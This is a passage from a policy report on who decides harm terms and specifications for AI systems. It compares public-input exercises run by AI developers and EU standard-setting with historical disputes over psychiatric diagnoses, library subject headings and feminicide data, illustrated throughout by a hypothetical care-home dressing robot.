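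Academic papers are a poor guide to what companies do. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that the labs' use of participation was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Labs generally consulted outside subject experts rather than members of the public. One interviewee had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these practices were, but the researchers had mostly recruited people interested in participation, who would probably have known of better examples.

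A larger and more recent survey points the same way. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on. Only 11% gave agency for the people affected as a reason for involving anyone. About 36 respondents (28%) said their system affected the general public, but only about five (4%) had involved the public. The researchers also interviewed ten practitioners, none of whom described setting a system's objectives with its users or other people it affected.

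Most of the 130 came from an online pool of paid research participants, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But there is a wide gap between the people the systems affected and the people the developers involved. Academic projects may have a similar but smaller gap. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory projects recruit, lists 24 papers that involved the people who use a system's decisions, such as staff in a care home, and 14 that involved the people subject to those decisions, such as the patients.

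*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, is much more encouraging. It classes 39 projects as community-led and three more as co-governance. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects. Different entry rules help explain the contrast with Delgado's eight projects out of 80. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, whereas Delgado and colleagues took any project that reported participatory methods. The atlas is therefore good evidence that community control of AI projects exists, but not of how common it is. Even in these projects, people seldom took part in developing the model (nine) or training it (16).

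The atlas is itself a classification, and anyone who thinks its categories misdescribe a project can propose a change through a separate queue. The atlas's stewards publish their decisions with the next release.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for choosing between possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to find out what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on.

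This was more than a rating exercise, since a participant could bring in an idea that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. But each statement then had to get past the researchers:

1. **Moderation.** Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
2. **Scoring.** Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.
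3. **Cut-off.** The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. That put the cut-off at 0.723.
4. **Rewording.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The scoring rule stops a large group from overriding a smaller one. A statement scores about 0.71 and fails if 95% of one group and 75% of the other agree with it, and scores about 0.74 and passes if 86% of each group agree. But the rule protects only groups that the software finds in the votes. If five care-home residents had taken part, their votes would have been scattered among a thousand others and would hardly have changed either percentage.

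Moderation may have mattered more than scoring. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. AI agents can now send emails and fill in web forms, so the reason is out of date, but participants had no way to restore the statement.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well in language and mathematics. This is the best evidence from any of the developer exercises that public input can change what a model does. Its main weakness is that Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either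 model followed its constitution, so a participant who had asked for answers that are easy to understand couldn't tell from these tests whether the model gave them.

The public's model was an experiment, but according to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the principles for its product. Anthropic had no obligation to add the principle or keep it. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff.

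In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz objects that the labs set the agenda for such exercises, that public input remains advisory, and that some exercises filter out people who know nothing about AI. The last objection applies to Huang and colleagues, who screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. That is understandable for a survey, but a patient can know that a machine has mistreated her without having read any news about AI.

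### A public ranking of AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project had run a similar exercise in June 2023 that dealt more directly with harms. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), a representative sample of 1,000 Americans could say what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public, and chose between pairs of answers. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the results would inform the company's model evaluations and its criteria for releasing models.

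The staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool. Participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. This is a strong argument for letting people add statements, because a survey limited to the staff's list would have produced a ranking that looked complete but left out the five statements people cared about most.

The staff still decided what the statements had in common. After the vote, they sorted the statements into 15 categories, from which they concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A different sorting might have led to another conclusion, since the categories were very uneven, with five statements under oversight and 32 under governance. The moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because they couldn't act on it. Participants could therefore say which dangers worried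 them but not that they would prefer to do without the technology, much as in the projects Delgado studied.

The top statement was a warning against relying too much on something people don't understand. Six participants discussed this and other concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable. In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it had already discussed the risk in its GPT-4 documentation. The participants had therefore raised the priority of a harm OpenAI had already identified. The reply lists several of OpenAI's existing programmes but no changes made because of the exercise. OpenAI may have made changes later, but they would be hard to trace to the exercise.

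### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI went further in 2025, when it used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts the company had selected. They also gave their reasons and scored criteria for judging the answers. They could write their own criteria, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

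The researchers then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the document. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because rankings don't capture objections to something all the options share. Suppose a patient watches four films of the dressing robot, which differ in speed and politeness, and in all four it takes her arm without asking. Her ranking may match the manufacturer's exactly even if she objects to being touched without permission. Her objection will appear only if she writes it in the comments and somebody reads them carefully.

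OpenAI analyzed participants' input in two ways. One model looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed changes to the Model Spec, and a researcher read the material and made proposals too. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI acknowledges that reading by hand won't scale, so larger exercises could lose the kind of remark that a harm vocabulary needs.

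OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check with the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that the public was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy than those lower down. HARM66+ makes the same division between fixed upper categories and open lower ones.

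The exercise went further than the risk ranking because it led to changes in a working document. But on the Democracy Levels it would be at L1, where the public makes recommendations and the organisation interprets them. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's public feedback mechanisms, so there may be further rounds.

### Discrimination in the EU's code of practice

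Public authorities also write lists of harms, and theirs can carry legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. A code of practice describes how they can comply. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts.

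The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, together with cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, from March 2025, the chairs had moved it to a second list of additional risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected, complaining to the Commission that the code was narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed on.

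The final text lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, each company must consider several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk of each type. The final text therefore gives discrimination more weight than the third draft did, since companies can't skip fundamental rights, but less than the first draft did.

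The change is defensible because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to models with high-impact capabilities, while a simple model can also discriminate, and other laws prohibit discrimination. Still, the episode shows how much the structure of a list matters. The drafters changed who has to look for discrimination, even though the word remained and nobody disputed that discrimination is harmful. The objectors had every opportunity to comment but no vote.

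### The European standards committee

Technical standards will specify much of what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is responsible for writing these standards.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the committee. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. A headcount can't show who won any particular argument, and company engineers often know best what a test can measure. Even so, a definition of harm that a company finds inconvenient would start with few likely supporters on the committee. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the work, but only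 the national standards bodies can vote, as at ISO.

In October 2025, with the committee's work well behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a final vote if the earlier round of voting and comment had gone well. This was a practical decision, because companies need the standards soon. But organisations with few staff, which already struggled to follow the work, now have fewer chances to object to a definition.

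### ARIA's sociotechnical strand

All the cases so far concern ordinary words. The only large attempt to bring public deliberation into formal specifications is part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals offered a total of £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months. This was about 6% of the programme's £59 million. Another £1 million was to follow for studies of its effects on society.

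The call covered how representative groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk, how to combine preferences that can't be reconciled, and how to hold the organisations that develop such systems to account. It didn't mention who chooses the symbols in which a specification is written. A team could have addressed this as part of deliberating about specifications, but a team that only asked people for their risk thresholds would also have answered the call.

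ARIA chose six teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads the project closest to this report's subject, "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". He also co-wrote the paper on the Democracy Levels. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is studying how to aggregate safety preferences. The other teams work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and privacy-preserving verification. The project leaders come from research institutes, universities and policy organisations, and none of the six project titles mentions an affected group.

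ARIA had hoped to get, among other results, decision-making procedures that a new AI research organisation it planned to fund through the programme could write into its bylaws. This might have created real decision rights, since bylaws bind the organisation that adopts them. But in November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan for specialised AI systems and stopped selecting that organisation. Other organisations could still adopt the procedures, but ARIA has no comparable power over those organisations.

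The revised thesis of May 2026 keeps the sociotechnical strand. According to Ammann, the programme moved £18 million intended for specialised AI into the technical toolkit, more than five times the £3.4 million offered to the sociotechnical teams. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, which is a sensible place to test proofs. But people are less likely to disagree about what counts as a firewall breach than about what counts as a patient's agreement, so the early applications may never test a disputed harm term.

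Teams that started in spring 2025 would have finished their 18 months around autumn 2026. The AI & Democracy Foundation describes its part as designing deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and coordinating their use, but reports no results on that page. Nobody seems to have published a formal specification whose terms came out of public deliberation. Until somebody does, the strand is evidence that a funder of formal methods takes the problem seriously, but we cannot learn from it whether deliberation produces symbols that engineers can use.

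### The five questions, case by case

| Case | Who could propose a term? | Who decided? | Was it binding? | Could people reopen it? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Participants, after 30 votes | Researchers, guided by votes | Only for a test model | No procedure | Less bias in the test model; one principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Public ranking of AI risks | Participants, in answer to a set question | Participants ranked statements; staff made the categories | No, but OpenAI had agreed to respond | No procedure | OpenAI's reply named no change |
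| OpenAI's Model Spec | Participants could write criteria for judging answers | OpenAI | No | If OpenAI runs another round | Some of the Model Spec |
| EU code of practice | Over 1,000 participants, through comments | The chairs and vice-chairs | For companies that sign | If officials review the code | Discrimination left the main list |
| European AI standards | Committee members and national bodies | National bodies, by vote | Voluntary, with legal advantages | When the standard is revised | Too early to tell |
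| ARIA's sociotechnical strand | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No published specification |

Members of the public could propose ideas in all three developer exercises but could not insist on any of them. Disabled contributors to *DisaBench* had more power because they could veto its categories, but the veto only let them keep terms out.

Most of what we know about these cases comes from the organisations that ran them, which give detailed accounts and are often frank about limits. These accounts are reliable on procedure, such as who could add a statement. They are weaker evidence of participants' influence, because a company that adopts a suggestion may have been planning the same change anyway. Surveys and interviews can show what practitioners think usually happens, but not what happened to any particular term.

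### Following disputed terms

A study could separate influence from coincidence by focusing on terms that the developer opposes. Suppose 40 care homes are about to introduce the dressing robot. Before any resident speaks, the manufacturer's engineers give the researchers a sealed list of every harm term they plan to include. Residents in each home then propose their own terms, with as much help as they need, and the researchers keep every proposal, including those a moderator would have rejected.

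Residents of one home might propose 20 terms. If 12 are already on the sealed list, the engineers learn nothing new from those. If the engineers gladly accept another five, participation has improved their knowledge, which is valuable but doesn't show that residents have gained any power. Whether the remaining three are adopted is better evidence of that, because the manufacturer would rather leave them out.

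The researchers would randomly assign half the homes to an advisory process and half to a contract that makes residents' decisions binding. An independent engineer would judge whether the robot could detect each term, so that the manufacturer couldn't reject terms simply by calling them infeasible. With three disputed terms per home, each group would have about 60. The researchers would record how many entered the specification and how many were still there two years later, after managers had changed and the manufacturer had released a new model.

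Observers would also count unasked grips and the other disputed harms in every home, using definitions fixed at the start and without relying on the robot's log. If many more disputed terms were adopted under the binding contract and the harms became less common, participation would have changed both decisions and the robot's behaviour. If the terms were adopted but the robot went on as before, the residents would have gained control of the document but not of the robot's behaviour. If similarly few disputed terms were adopted in both halves, the sceptics would be right that even a formal right changes little when the manufacturer controls everything else.

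Some of this work could begin with existing records. Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymized statements and votes, and OpenAI released its data too. A researcher could follow each rejected idea through Anthropic's exercise and see whether moderation, scoring or rewording removed it. But neither company wrote down in advance what it would have done without public input, so researchers can't tell from the records which of the surviving ideas were included because participants proposed them.

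## Who decided the terms: evidence from medicine, libraries and public records

The AI exercises are only a few years old, so we don't yet know whether the terms they changed will last. Doctors, librarians and activists have argued over categories for much longer. In their disputes, we can trace the first objection, which body made the decision, what new wording it chose, and how that wording affected the people it described.

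### Homosexuality in the American psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the DSM, a manual of mental disorders that clinicians use in many countries. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a review of the history, quotes the first edition (1952), which called homosexuality a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second (1968) called it a "sexual deviation".

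According to Jack Drescher's history *Out of DSM* (2015), some gay activist groups of the mid-twentieth century accepted the diagnosis of homosexuality as a mental disorder because it seemed better than being thought immoral. If the APA had consulted gay organisations in the 1950s, it might have heard support for the diagnosis.

Other activists saw the diagnosis as a major cause of stigma. After the Stonewall riots of 1969 in New York, they disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. They also pressed psychiatrists to look at research that the profession had mostly ignored. Three years of argument followed in journals and committees, as *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* recounts.

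The APA's Nomenclature Committee concluded that mental disorders regularly cause distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does not. On 15 December 1973 the Board of Trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the APA's list of mental disorders. Psychoanalysts objected, so the APA put the decision to its members. Of the 10,000 who voted, 58% supported the removal, according to *The weight of harm*.

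Protesters got the question onto the agenda, and psychiatrists settled it by voting. Nobody had designed a way for gay people to take part, and those who didn't belong to the APA had no vote.

The removal was also incomplete. The APA later introduced "egodystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people distressed by their own orientation, and dropped it only in 1987, as *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* notes. The committee's test had allowed such a diagnosis, since people whom others despise may well be distressed.

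After 1973, psychiatrists could no longer cite the DSM to show that homosexuality was in itself an illness. It is harder to say how much the vote improved care or reduced stigma, because laws and attitudes were also changing for other reasons. One way to separate the effects would be to compare clinics that used the DSM with clinics that used the World Health Organization's classification, which kept a diagnosis of homosexuality until its tenth edition.

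### Gender incongruence in ICD-11

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes that classification, the International Classification of Diseases. Its tenth edition, ICD-10, listed "transsexualism" and "gender identity disorder of childhood" among the mental and behavioural disorders. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* (2017) reports that the European Parliament and transgender organisations, including Global Action for Trans Equality, called on WHO to move them out of that category.

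A WHO working group on sexual disorders and sexual health did the drafting. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood* (2016) quotes the group's conclusion that it was time to "abandon the psychopathological model of transgender people". WHO's member states adopted the new edition, ICD-11, in 2019, more than 25 years after the previous one, so people who objected to a term in ICD-10 had to wait a long time for a new edition.

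In ICD-11, the diagnosis of "gender incongruence" has a new definition and is now in a chapter on sexual health. It requires a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and unconventional behaviour alone is not enough. ICD-11 also drops two older diagnoses concerning cross-dressing, because the behaviour causes no inherent harm.

WHO kept gender incongruence as a category instead of removing it altogether, as the APA had done with homosexuality. Although the label could stigmatise people, many health systems provide treatment only to those with a diagnosis, and *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* (2022) explains that WHO kept the category to preserve their access to care.

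Care homes may face a similar choice. Suppose a home classes some residents as "high dependency", which gives them extra staff but also lets the dressing robot hold them without asking. A resident who hates the label might still want the extra staff, so changing what the label permits would be better for her than deleting it.

This case included some designed participation, since researchers surveyed stakeholders about the proposed criteria. But the working group had already drafted those criteria, and WHO could decide what to do with the answers.

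People whose health service follows ICD-11 can now get the diagnosis they need for treatment without having a mental disorder on their record. But the DSM still includes "gender dysphoria", so a patient's classification can depend on which manual the clinic uses.

### "Illegal aliens" at the Library of Congress

Librarians attach standard phrases, called subject headings, to book records so that readers can find everything on a topic. Thousands of local libraries rely on the headings of the US Library of Congress, which adopted a variant of "Illegal aliens" in 1980 and the phrase itself in 1993.

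Students at Dartmouth College came across the heading in 2014 while doing research. With the college's librarians, they asked the Library to replace it with "Undocumented immigrants", according to Literary Hub's *The Library of Congress will no longer use “aliens” and “illegal aliens”*. Their campaign made little progress until the American Library Association took it up.

In March 2016 the Library of Congress proposed updating nearly 100 headings. "Aliens" would become "Noncitizens", and two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", would replace "Illegal aliens". According to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016), about 6,900 records were to be revised.

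Within weeks Representative Diane Black, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop the changes. According to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* (2016), a House subcommittee that helps set the Library's budget then instructed it to keep headings that matched the wording of federal immigration law. The library associations replied that cataloguers choose headings partly by how often writers use a term, and that the Associated Press had stopped using "illegal alien". The Library did not go ahead with the changes.

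Some libraries acted before the Library of Congress did. Harvard dropped the heading from its catalogue in early 2021, as The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’* reported, and UWM Libraries in Wisconsin were planning a replacement with the rest of their university system. The Library of Congress announced in November 2021 that it would use "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", and made the change the next month.

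Seven years after the petition, the old heading was gone, but the students had not got the term they asked for, and the word "illegal", which the 2016 proposal would have removed, remained. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the decision "Orwellian", while some librarians thought the new terms still dehumanised people.

Readers benefit modestly. A student can look for books about her family's situation without using a phrase she finds insulting. But federal law still uses the word "alien", and immigrants gained no right to be consulted about the next heading.

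### Homosaurus and the Brian Deer classification

Other groups wrote their own terms. The Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms for libraries and archives, grew out of a list of Dutch keywords that staff at an Amsterdam documentation centre began in 1982. St-Amour, Adolpho and colleagues (2026), who belong to the collective that runs the project, explain in *Building and sustaining the Homosaurus, an inclusive LGBTQ+ linked data vocabulary* that standard vocabularies often left out queer concepts or described them in ways that made material hard to find.

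Anyone can suggest a term. The English-language committee considers whether the relevant communities use it widely and whether mainstream vocabularies already cover it well. One member drafts a definition and links the term to any matching Library of Congress heading. The whole committee must approve the draft, and the committees for other languages then review it before the next half-yearly release.

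The early versions were incomplete even though the community controlled them. They covered gay and lesbian subjects, and treated white, cisgender gay men in the most depth. Editors later expanded the list and worked with other groups, including organisations of asexual and intersex people. Versions in other languages also used to be mostly translations of the English. Each concept now has an identifier that isn't tied to any language, and a Spanish term can exist without an English equivalent.

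More than 150 institutions say they use the Homosaurus, from national libraries to small volunteer archives. The count relies on self-reporting, so the true number could be higher, or lower if some have stopped using it. Two decisions in 2016 probably helped it spread. Its editors limited it to LGBTQ+ subjects so that libraries could use it alongside general headings. The Library of Congress, whose terms this independent vocabulary was meant to supplement, also gave it a code in the standard format for catalogue records.

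Its funding was less independent. In April 2025 the US government cancelled a grant for a Spanish version, though the team still finished it.

Brian Deer, a Mohawk librarian, replaced the standard library classification scheme instead of adding to it. Library Journal's *Indigenous Academic Library Serves as a Model for Centering First Nations Cultures* describes the scheme he designed at the library of Canada's National Indian Brotherhood between 1974 and 1976. He built each of his schemes around one collection and the concerns of local Indigenous people, with categories such as land claims, treaty rights and Elders' stories. He wrote new schemes when he moved to other libraries.

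Later users have kept to that principle. X̱wi7x̱wa Library at the University of British Columbia has its own version, and its guide *Indigenous Knowledge Organization* warns other libraries that each implementation is unique. *Adapting Brian Deer for the ACCI Library* explains that a Cree institute chose the scheme because it could adapt the categories to its collection and use traditional names for peoples and places.

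UBC Library says that the scheme is "not widely used". It has no implementation standards, so libraries apply it inconsistently. Deer was trying to serve the people who used a particular library, so wide adoption is a poor measure of whether he succeeded, though such inconsistency would be a serious fault in a tool for sharing records.

### Feminicide records

Feminicide is the killing of women for reasons connected with their gender. Latin American activists introduced the Spanish word *feminicidio* to draw attention to the state's part in allowing such killings. Official records often list the deaths simply as homicides, so activists keep their own, compiled mostly from news reports.

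*Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 people from ten such projects in Latin America, Spain and the United States. One of the researchers runs one of the projects, so this is partly an insider's account. Each group decides whom to count. Some only mark whether a death was a feminicide, while others distinguish types, such as the murder of a trans woman or the murder of a woman's loved one to hurt her. Many intentionally depart from the legal definition, which is often limited to killings by partners. In Brazil, the project Uma por Uma recorded dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities had classified as feminicides.

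The groups also keep revising their terms. Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous women, goes back through 4,000 cases whenever it adds a field. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA stopped recording how many children a victim had because she felt the women mattered in their own right, not as mothers.

The groups shared software despite their different definitions. In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe an alert system they designed with activists, which 26 groups were using. Each group chooses its own search terms, regions and news sources. A machine-learning classifier then scores the articles, and the system emails the group those that seem relevant. For Women Count USA, the system searched about 15,000 stories a day and passed on fewer than 1%. Wilcox reported finding 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen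 before.

The standard English classifier worked well for groups that tracked all gender-related killings but badly for those that tracked killings of trans, Black or Indigenous women in the United States, partly because news reports often omit or misstate these victims' identities. The team built separate models for these groups, and in early results a much higher share of the returned articles was relevant. A shared tool can therefore work better for some definitions than others, even when every group is free to write its own.

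A later project tried to agree on terms across countries. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries on a list of good and bad practices in news coverage of violence against women. They wanted a labelled dataset that might support AI tools for journalists. The researchers drafted the list, and participants in the first workshop proposed additions, such as using the passive voice to excuse a killer.

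One list for everyone proved impractical. Participants disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a crime, and translation changed what some entries meant. An English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase people have long used to excuse the killings it describes.

The team then held separate workshops in Spanish and English and aimed for what Gao and colleagues call "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough for one technical purpose in one setting. The Spanish-speaking group, mostly from Latin America, reached a working agreement. The English-speaking group found this harder because its members came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya. Gao and colleagues add that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A manufacturer and the residents of a care home might not share commitments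 in this way.

Public health researchers argue for common definitions of femicide. *Understudied and underaddressed* (2024) reports that conflicting definitions in Europe make it hard to establish how common femicide is, and *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data* (2025) calls unified definitions an essential first step. But *Understudied and underaddressed* also cites United Nations figures showing that records of four in ten female homicides lack the context needed to classify them, such as the killer's relationship to the victim. A common definition would not supply that missing information. If officials recorded the relationship and any earlier violence, researchers could use the same records to count deaths under either a legal definition or an activist one.

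The records matter to some families. One woman wept at the prospect of seeing her mother in the Sovereign Bodies Institute's database, because her mother had always felt that she didn't matter. Effects on the law are harder to trace. Activism contributed to new legislation in the region, but it included mass demonstrations as well as data, and the interviews can't show how much each contributed.

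### What moved the decisions

Outside pressure mattered most where an established institution controlled the terms. It got homosexuality onto the APA's agenda and "Illegal aliens" onto the Library's. In both cases the objectors also needed professionals who could put the complaint in a form the institution accepted, such as a test for mental disorder or evidence of how writers use a word. Pressure can also block a change, as when members of Congress took only weeks to stop one that students had campaigned for over two years.

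Designed participation had a smaller role. It was used to test the wording of ICD-11, and it improved the list of reporting practices, but in these cases it never took a decision away from an institution that wanted to keep it. The feminicide workshops came closest to shared authorship, but the researchers there had wanted to share the work from the start.

People who controlled a separate vocabulary got the terms they wanted without asking permission, but they had to maintain it, often as volunteers, and persuade others to use it. A group facing an unwilling institution may do best to keep using its own terms, linked to the official ones, while it campaigns to change the official list.

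These cases are a biased sample, because people tend to write about campaigns that succeeded. Suppose 100 groups campaign to change a term and ten succeed. If historians write about eight of the successes and two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 10%. A fairer study would take every change proposed to the Library of Congress over ten years and compare the acceptance rates of proposals that had outside campaigns or professional backing with those that had neither.

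Even a fair sample would provide little evidence about manufacturers. A library loses little except staff time when it changes a heading. The dressing robot's manufacturer might have to pay for a sensor and accept a slower robot, so it has more reason to resist.

### Cataloguers can bend a category

While Congress was blocking the new heading, librarians could still add a better term to a book's record, and readers could find the book. People could use their judgement to work around a bad vocabulary, but a verifier can't interpret the dressing robot's symbols that flexibly. A five-year delay over a heading is insulting and inconvenient, but the same delay over HoldPerson would leave patients without protection from grips they didn't ask for.

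When a diagnosis moves to a different chapter, as happened in ICD-11, its definition need not change, and a doctor can carry on treating the patient as before. In a formal specification, moving a term can change what the system does, because rules often apply to a whole category. Suppose the robot must stop and call a nurse after any event classed as BodilyHarm, and HoldPerson is in that class. If somebody moves HoldPerson to a new class called ConsentViolation, the rule no longer covers it, even though the definition of HoldPerson and the wording of the rule are the same. Engineers would have to check every rule that mentions either class.

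The feminicide groups' way of sharing software suits monitoring better than controlling a robot. Their alert system can include doubtful articles because an activist reads each one and decides whether the death counts as feminicide. Care homes could likewise share a program that flags possible rough handling on video, and each apply their own definition. But the robot itself must decide within about a second whether to close its gripper, with no one to correct it.

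The groups can also recode old cases because the news reports or other sources still exist. Residents who win a new term can do the same only if the home has kept recordings, because the robot's log won't include what happened to them before they won it.

Harvard could drop a heading on its own because it controlled its catalogue. A care home that buys a sealed robot can't do the same unless it has a contract that lets it add terms and rules, and access to the sensor data needed to detect when they apply. Otherwise its residents would have to petition the manufacturer, as the Dartmouth students petitioned the Library of Congress.
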